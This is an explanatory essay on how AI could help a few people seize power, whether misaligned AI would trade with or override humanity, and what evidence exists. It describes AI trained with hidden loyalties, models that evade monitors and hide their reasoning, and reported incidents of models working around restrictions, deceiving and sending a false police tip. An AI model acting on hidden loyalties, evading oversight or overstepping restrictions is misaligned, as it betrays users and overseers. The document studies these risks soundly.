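The most straightforward way to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president could automate the army, the police and the civil service for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, and insist that the systems obey the president's orders. Nothing would seem wrong until the president gave an illegal order, and by then there might be nobody left who could refuse it. Partial automation could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

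Hidden loyalties would let someone seize power without already holding high office. The head of an AI company could train systems to behave normally in every test but secretly serve him or her. If those systems helped develop their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and after a few generations no human would need to be involved. A government might buy them for its weapons or its offices and discover the hidden loyalty only when they stopped obeying it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that insiders could also plant instructions in military AI, and that hackers might find an automated army a particularly attractive target. A successful cyberattack could let the attacker use the army's weapons rather than just destroy them.

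This possibility exposes an ambiguity in the test case of AI that does what its "developer or user" wants. An AI with a hidden loyalty to its developer fits that description and is perfectly aligned from the developer's point of view, even though it betrays its user.

The remaining route that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and have it plan strategy, break into computer systems, design weapons and work out how to persuade or blackmail opponents. It would be like having a huge staff of experts, none of whom would resign or talk to a journalist. The plotters would not have to wait for the army to automate, so slow adoption of AI elsewhere in society would offer less protection. They could use their advantage to gain power step by step until they were strong enough to take the rest by force.

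In each case the plotters need fewer people who might refuse. Kapp needed clerks to sign payments and Yoon needed soldiers to drag legislators out of their seats, but AI that follows instructions would do both jobs.

Using AI to seize and keep power may not be easy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into why rulers both need and fear their armies, since a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. AI does not remove this problem, because it makes the state more capable but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. If a dictator's police run on a company's software, the company could turn against the dictator, as generals could before. Rival governments and companies would have powerful AI too. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would also have to trust it with control of that country. If the AI turned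 out to be subtly misaligned, it could take power itself, and the plotters would already have disabled the people and institutions best able to stop it.

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument that one could happen rests on how earlier coups failed and on what AI may soon be able to do. In one respect, this argument is easier to accept than the takeover argument, because it doesn't require AI to develop goals of its own. It assumes instead that some people want to rule a country, and many people have already tried to.

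### How fast a few people could seize power

Power concentration can happen suddenly, though writers often group it with the slow scenario because both involve people losing leverage. A coup usually succeeds or fails within days. Even if a government spent ten years automating its army and debated every purchase in public, an illegal order could turn that army against the public overnight. Hidden loyalties in AI systems would be harder to notice beforehand. Exclusive access to AI would be most dangerous while the technology was improving quickly, because any lead would then give a larger advantage.

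For someone outside the ruling group, an AI-enabled coup might look much like the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Systems that seemed reliable would suddenly stop serving the public, and nobody could make them start again. But a human would be giving the orders, and that person would presumably want at least some people to survive, whereas a misaligned AI might not care.

Power can also concentrate slowly. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that in recent times, democracies have declined more often through elected leaders gradually extending their own powers than through classic coups. AI could also help such leaders by making it cheaper to watch opponents and control information. A leader might weaken the courts over several years and then use loyal AI to ignore the next election, so one country could go through both the slow process and the sudden one.

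People disagree about whether even an extreme concentration of power would be an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that it would not be one in the strict sense, even if a single billionaire killed almost everyone else and lived in great luxury, because humans would still control the future. Another commenter found this disgusting and said that such a future would lose nearly all the variety of human life. The first view relies on a definition that considers only whether some humans are in control, which few people whose lives were at stake would accept.

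AI that follows instructions could also make the rule of a few last longer. Many dictatorships have ended when the ruler died or when the people who carried out the orders stopped doing so. AI that follows instructions would keep carrying them out, and a ruler could try to preserve the regime by ordering the AI to keep enforcing the same rules after the ruler's death.

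## Would powerful AI systems trade with people or override them?

If AI systems had aims of their own, people could not rely on them to follow instructions and would need another way to influence them. Someone who does not care about you may still treat you well because your work is useful, because you own something they would rather buy than steal, or because you could hurt them if they attacked you. Optimists think at least one of these reasons would last, so powerful AI systems would trade with people instead of overriding them, while Yudkowsky thinks none would last.

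### A peaceful loss of power

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's case for optimism about welfare after full automation, accepts that people may end up with very little power relative to AI. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he asked whether this would be bad if it happened gradually and peacefully. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people became much richer. Barnett added that AI systems might have interests that matter morally. If so, their gains should count too, and people could accept their independence as parents accept their children's.

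Barnett had made a related complaint in April 2024 about a philosophical paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He thought its definition of disempowerment was too vague, because it could cover a world in which people received less than 1% of all income but lived very well.

Another commenter asked Barnett what people would have to trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retired people do. He said the law would protect their property, as it already protects individuals who would be helpless against a united society, a vulnerability Tyler Cowen also pointed out. The commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats.

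Laws against theft survive today partly because almost anyone could be the next victim. AI systems might want such laws for the same reason, but they could protect one another's property without protecting ours, just as American courts defended settlers' title to land that the government had taken from Native Americans. The comparison with aristocrats has another weakness, because AI systems need electricity and cooling but not crops or breathable air. The people who replaced the aristocrats needed the same food, water and air as they did, so an aristocrat could live comfortably in the new society.

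The moral part of Barnett's argument also depends on whether AI systems can feel. He thinks distinguishing minds by whether they can feel is more defensible than distinguishing people from machines. By that standard, gains to AI systems that felt nothing would not make up for anything people lost.

### What a person's work would be worth

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is larger at some tasks than at others. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost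 fees.

Alice would not pay Betty more than $500, however. In general, a buyer who can use a machine instead will pay a person no more than this:

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of machine work ÷ number of times more the machine does in an hour

Comparative advantage guarantees that a person can find some trade that benefits both sides, but that trade may not pay a living wage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of machine work costs $1, and that in an hour a machine does 1,000 times as much design work as a person but only 20 times as much sorting. The person's comparative advantage is then in sorting, but no buyer will pay them more than 5 cents an hour for it, because a machine does the same amount for that price. A ten-hour day would bring in at most 50 cents, while the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day.

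*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses had a comparative advantage in some kind of work throughout this decline, but the work was often worth less than their hay.

Buyers would pay people more if machine work were expensive. If computer chips were so scarce that the same hour of machine work cost $400, a buyer might pay a person up to $20 an hour for sorting. Salib and Goldstein hope for such a shortage. An AI that never had enough chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need advanced chips to live. But if the AI were short of energy, it would have a reason to get rid of people, who need energy too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable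 AI might solve its energy problem by inventing fusion reactors, so that only chips would be scarce. But a high price for chips is also a reason to build more chip factories, so people's wages would depend on a shortage that the most capable engineers in the world were trying to end.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they would within 100 years. He did not conclude that people would starve, since they could live on other income, such as dividends. His hopes for a peaceful decline therefore depend on people keeping their property, which requires AI systems to find it better to respect that property than to take it.

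### How much people could keep without a fight

In the discussion of the 2024 paper, Barnett argued that AI systems would compromise with people, because many social scientists think war is usually more costly and risky than trade for rational, well-informed parties that can negotiate.

The standard version of this reasoning comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two sides want to divide a total, which we can count as 1. War would give everything to the winner but destroy something along the way, so each side should accept any share that is at least as good as what it expects from fighting. If p is the AI's chance of winning and c is what it expects war to cost it, as a fraction of the total, then:

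smallest share the AI accepts = p − c

largest share people can keep = 1 − p + c

The numbers below are again only illustrations.

| Situation | AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Smallest share the AI accepts | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AI much stronger | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| AI stronger still | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.99985 | 0.00015 |

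The first row fits an example from Salib and Goldstein in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 40% of the resources from a war, and the two can bargain over the 20% that war would destroy.

In the second row, people can keep at most 1.5%, and they might get much less. They would almost certainly lose a war, so they would have to accept nearly any offer. But if AI had made the economy 100 times larger, 1.5% of it would be 1.5 times the size of today's world economy. Barnett has this kind of outcome in mind when he objects to calling people disempowered merely because their share is small.

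In the third row, the economy is just as large, but people would have at most 1.5% of what the world produces today, or roughly $200 a year each.

### Why a deal could fail

If AI systems kept getting stronger, people who made a deal in the first row would have to worry about ending up in the third. The AI might promise never to renegotiate, but once it was strong enough, no court could enforce that promise. People who foresaw this might prefer to attack while they still had an even chance of winning, and the AI, expecting an attack, might strike first. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

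In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks conflict between people and AI is especially prone to this problem because AI can improve in sudden jumps and may help improve itself. Some of the things the two sides would need to negotiate would also change the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to let people install an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to let an AI improve itself.

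The two sides could also disagree about who would win. Suppose each expects war to reduce its payoff by 0.1. The AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it demands at least 0.6. People think their own chance is 60%, so they demand at least 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and each side has a motive to bluff. People may also refuse to believe that they need to negotiate with a machine.

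These are reasons war might break out between sides strong enough to hurt each other. Goldstein does not apply the model to an AI that is far stronger than people, and notes that nobody uses such models to explain why humans step on anthills. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and its losses from fighting approach zero, the share it would concede also approaches zero.

### Whether legal rights could make cooperation pay

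Salib and Goldstein want to change the law before AI becomes that strong. At present AI companies own their systems and can delete or retrain them at will. An AI with aims of its own would expect its owner to do so, and people would expect it to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe the result with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
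| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack nobody would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would help. People would give something up by granting it and get nothing back, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would gain. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges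 bring each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein's calculation counts later gains as much as earlier ones. They write that discounting later gains would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. A 1% risk of attack before each exchange would have much the same effect. Trade could still be the better choice if the exchanges became more valuable over time, but both sides would have to trust that this would happen.

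Fear could ruin cooperation even if both sides preferred it, since a side that expects an attack does better by striking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, when AI is still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Saumitra Jha, the economist who studied the Indian cities, traced their tolerance to the fact that each group could provide services the other could not easily copy. These findings are encouraging about trade in general, but an AI that can do everything people do would not depend on them in this way.

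Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not protect people from an AI that could defeat them with almost no losses. They expect rights to reduce the risk from moderately powerful AI, unless it used its earnings to become unstoppable. To prevent this, they would not give AI a right to improve itself, copy itself or keep its activities private. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI tried to seize power. If this raised the AI's cost of war from 0.005 to 0.05 in the second row of the bargaining table, the most people could keep would rise from 1.5% to 6%. But an AI with a 99% chance of winning might be able to disable the system first.

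One of Fabien Roger's conditions for avoiding gradual disempowerment was withholding property rights from AI until people were confident that it shared human values. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI those rights because it might not share those values. A later paper, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), partly reconciles the two positions by proposing "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run but people would own. If an AI broke the law, a court could take money and computing power from its company. The owners would have a legal claim to the profits, but the claim would be worthless if courts could no longer enforce it.

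### Yudkowsky's reply about sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that did not care about people would have no reason to leave them their sunlight. He is replying to people who expect superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. Earth gets less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. But $77 is about the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault would not send you $77 unless he wanted to, even though he would not miss it.

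Yudkowsky does not think people could buy the sunlight either. Arnault would pay you $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that much and could not get one for less. Comparative advantage does not solve this problem, because the standard calculation assumes that both parties will continue to exist whether or not they trade. European settlers could gain from trading with Native Americans, but they could sometimes gain more by taking their land.

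Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's work is worth 50 cents a day to an AI, and that the land that feeds them could earn the AI $5 a day as a solar farm. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains even more by taking the land, unless taking it costs more than $4.50 a day. Trade does not protect people who can do little to resist and who live on resources worth more to the AI than their work.

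This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on trade alone, but a weaker one to someone who expects AI to care about people a little. If an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. Yudkowsky agrees that the sacrifice would be trivial for an AI that wanted to make it, but he does not believe that developers know how to make an AI want to. The dispute then shifts from trade to whether training can give AI the right goals.

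### When power for AI would mean powerlessness for people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) examines the step from AI gaining power to people losing it, which the takeover argument often skips. He distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. The claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power is about power to do things, and one side can gain that kind of power without the other losing any, as when a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and patients become healthier. The takeover argument therefore needs a further premise to show that people would lose power as AI gains it.

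AI might seek power over people to use their work or stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires AI to be in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but weak enough to have a reason to, because it still needs their work or their resistance could still threaten it. That zone might not exist, or AI might pass through it. Even within the zone, force would have to work better than trade, and people could fight back with help from any AI systems still on their side.

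An AI above the zone could still ruin people by taking the resources they need to live. Bales thinks this depends mainly on whether its goals have limits, since an AI with a small, short task would need few resources.

People could also lose only some of their power. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy, perhaps because people have weapons that would make an attack on Earth too risky. People would have no say in the future of civilisation as a whole, but they could still live well. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. The scenario resembles the outcome in which people keep 1.5% of a vastly larger economy, and Barnett would probably find it acceptable.

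Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI becomes far more capable than people and has goals without limits. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he is sceptical of a takeover.

The takeover argument therefore also contains a claim about bargaining. For AI to override people, they must have something it wants, and it must be better off taking it than trading for it. People's leverage would have to fall to almost nothing, leaving them with little to offer that the AI could not get more easily without them and little ability to do damage if it attacks. In the bargaining-power argument, people's leverage over employers and governments falls in a similar way, so anyone who thinks people will always have something valuable to offer has a reason to doubt both arguments. If AI does make people's work and military service worthless,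 they also cannot count on trade to protect them from AI with aims of its own.

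## What has been measured about each danger

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, or a country that can do without its people's work, so researchers measure steps that might lead to either. They test whether AI systems deceive people or ignore restrictions, count jobs, and study how people use chatbots. Uuk and colleagues ask whether studies of loss of control measure what they are meant to measure, whether they cover all of it, and whether their results would hold in the real world. These questions apply equally to research on bargaining power.

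### Traits an AI would need for a takeover

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight traits that could help an AI escape human control. Three of them separately scored each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote. They labeled a study "speculative" if it failed seriously on any question. A study that raised milder doubts on most questions counted as weak evidence for or against the trait, and only a study that raised few doubts could count as strong evidence.

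| Trait | Meaning | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals without supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's beliefs or behaviour | Weakly plausible |
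| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers without help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Overall, they judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible". This rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability, so loss of control could still be very likely.

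The grade is low mainly because the studies had flaws, not because AI systems behaved well in them. Deception has the broadest evidence, with several independent demonstrations, but researchers often set up artificial situations that encouraged it. In those situations, a model may be imitating a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing a goal. No study gave strong evidence that its results would hold in ordinary use. Better evidence on the most dangerous traits may be impossible to get, since nobody can responsibly let an AI try to spread across the real internet.

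The grade for situational awareness is the least stable. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible". A model can answer questions about itself because it has memorised text about language models, and the best study found evidence against real self-knowledge. However, Rendall and colleagues more recently observed that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, which fits poorly with the grade.

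Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. The grades were still modest, which is a good reason not to treat any one demonstration as proof. But the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025. They also examine the traits one at a time, whereas a takeover would require several of them in the same system.

### Unintended behaviour in 2026

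Some newer evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

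Fortune described one of these cases in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The websites were real even when the tasks were tests, so these incidents are partial evidence against the claim that AI misbehaves only in artificial settings. They also fit the prediction that AI trained to succeed will treat a restriction as an obstacle. But they are poor evidence of long-term aims, because an AI could ignore a restriction just to finish the task it was given.

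In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

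Both sides can use this case. OpenAI tried to make the model trustworthy and failed, which supports the claim that training can produce the wrong behaviour. But its tests revealed the problem and it gave up a release, much as Carlsmith expected companies to do. The case does not show whether the same tests would catch a model that was better at hiding its faults.

Misbehavior by AI models may be getting harder to detect. Developers often look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more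 often went unnoticed by a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, developers may find it hard to make models more capable without also making their reasoning harder to monitor.

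This weakens Kraus's suggestion that cheap language models could watch a more powerful AI for signs of plotting. But the institute told the models to escape or to control their reasoning, so its tests don't show whether they would choose to do either on their own. The evidence that AI can evade oversight is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has lasting aims that would lead it to try. None of these studies tests whether an AI could defeat humanity.

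### Whether employers need fewer people

The evidence on jobs comes from the real economy rather than an artificial setting, but it is much harder to tell what AI has caused.

The best-known results come from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compared AI-exposed jobs, which have many tasks that AI can do, with jobs that have few. After they allowed for problems affecting whole firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

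A 19% gap is large for the young people affected, but it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs. A relative gap can grow if employment rises faster elsewhere, and some of the people who missed out may have found other work.

Hiring followed a similar pattern in France, where the Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. Employers may be leaving junior posts empty while keeping experienced staff, in which case total employment would shrink only slowly, as people retired or left.

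Canada's national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least that part of the decline, and it may explain some of the decline in exposed jobs too. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as companies were starting to use chatbots, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

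The largest estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and a group called RAISE US. Axios described the report in *1m+ missing jobs*. The two groups estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

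The fall of 700,000 white-collar jobs is a count. The 1.5 million figure is less certain because it also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Even the larger figure is only about 1% of American jobs.

Still, these studies are among the first signs that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin, since workers lose bargaining power when other employers stop hiring. The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere are evidence against the stronger claim that the economy is already starting to function without people.

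### From fewer jobs to less influence

Hiring can fall without people losing political influence. People without work can still vote, and governments have often paid more attention to unemployment as it rose. Almost all production, most tax revenue and every army still depend on people. The missing jobs are mostly junior office jobs, whose holders never had much power to bring a country to a halt. If employment shifts from offices to warehouses and building sites, workers as a group might become better able to stop production by striking.

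By the standards that Uuk and colleagues apply to studies of AI, the employment studies are realistic but do badly at measuring what matters, because none of them measures how much an employer or government would lose if people stopped cooperating.

Work inside companies is changing in ways that job counts don't show. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report by an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. A supervisor the company can't do without still has leverage, perhaps more than before. But Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August position paper that people who must repeatedly approve an AI's actions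 may stop paying attention, and may lose the skills they need to supervise it. They could then keep their jobs while their supervision became a formality.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the broader process directly. According to EconoTimes, they would track AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, the amount of cultural content it produces, and its use in policy and law. They do not say how high any of these measures would have to go before people should act. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud also pointed to an emerging project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, meant to track how much agency people are losing.

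Tracking what people could still withhold would be more useful than an index of how much AI does. Such an index could mislead, because people may gain leverage from AI that still needs them for essential tasks. Researchers could estimate, for instance, how much a day of strikes reduces output, how many people a government needs to run its police, and what share of tax revenue comes from people's work. Personal income tax and social security contributions provide nearly half of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so a large, lasting fall in that share would be a serious warning.

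Political scientists have tried to measure influence over government. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared what Americans wanted on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what the government later did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups, the wishes of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most policies, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Repeating such a study as AI spreads could show whether politicians are paying less attention to ordinary people.

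It would still be hard to tell whether AI was responsible, because democracy began declining long before chatbots could replace workers. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates how democratic countries are, reported in 2025 that autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in more than twenty years.

### How often chatbots distort people's decisions

The largest study of how AI affects individual users' control over their own lives is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used automated tools to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without reading users' messages themselves.

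They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: giving the user false beliefs about reality, replacing the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or leading the user to act against their own values. They usually could not see what the user did next, so they counted a conversation as risky if it had the potential to do any of these things.

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe cases of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Anthropic says that AI's influence on such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Still, if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 600,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs every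 week.

In one pattern, users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages, emojis included, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next instruction. Some later regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude endorsed users' elaborate beliefs that someone was persecuting them.

Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the kind of person who gives ratings may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a bad sign for companies that train AI on what users like and supports Davidson's worry that people may prefer AI that flatters them.

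The study is weak evidence for the bargaining-power argument, because a person can take a chatbot's bad romantic advice and still have an employer who needs them. Its definitions may also exclude the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Under them, someone who can no longer find their way without satellite navigation has lost a skill but is not disempowered. A government that handed every decision to an excellent AI adviser might not count as disempowered either, even if its ministers could no longer govern without the adviser.

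### Expert estimates of catastrophe by 2030

In surveys, experts have rated the two dangers on a single scale, though not a very precise one. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody took further precautions, and once assuming practical, affordable ones.

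| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency | Over 5% | Over 5% |

Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, but the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions.

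The survey's categories match the two arguments only loosely. Dangerous capabilities include those that criminals could misuse, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. The category of AI pursuing its own goals is closer to that argument. Power centralisation covers unequal access to AI's benefits as well as control by a small group. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the survey, counts handing key decisions to AI as loss of human agency, so that category is closest to passive loss of control.

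In the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, a catastrophe starts at more than one million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or an equally serious harm to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. COVID-19 killed several times that many people, and Hurricane Katrina did enough financial damage to qualify. A catastrophe on this scale can therefore fall far short of the near-extinction that a headline such as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) may suggest.

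Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One definition required 800 million deaths.

The survey cannot settle which danger is greater. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 12% to 25% for power centralisation and about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Only 80 of them claimed expertise in power centralisation, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues add that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophe from an attack than from slow economic change. The estimates also run only to 2030, which leaves out most of the period in which people might gradually lose their leverage.

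Experts thought precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by almost half, and the chance of one from power centralisation by somewhat less. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. But the difference is small, and each expert may have imagined different precautions.

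### What the public fears

Americans worry about both dangers. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both main parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

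Fears about work are similarly common. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. None of this is evidence of how large either danger is. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival might think the chance of extinction is one in three or one in a thousand.

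The polls show that more than a small group of doomers takes extinction seriously. They could also help test the public's political influence, since most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and researchers can see whether their government responds. If it doesn't, that one case would prove little, because governments ignored majorities long before AI.

### Results that would count against each argument

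People who expect a sudden takeover predict that a misaligned AI will behave well until it can win, so good behaviour in ordinary tests does little to refute their argument. Tests on models whose aims researchers already know are more informative. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. If auditors kept succeeding with much more capable models, including models trained to resist them, it would be harder to believe that AI could hide its aims until it was too late.

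The argument would also be weaker if models worked around restrictions less often as they became more capable, in both tests and real use. The 2026 evidence is not encouraging, but a few reported incidents cannot establish a trend. Anthropic counted incidents in its own systems, and a company that looks harder will find more.

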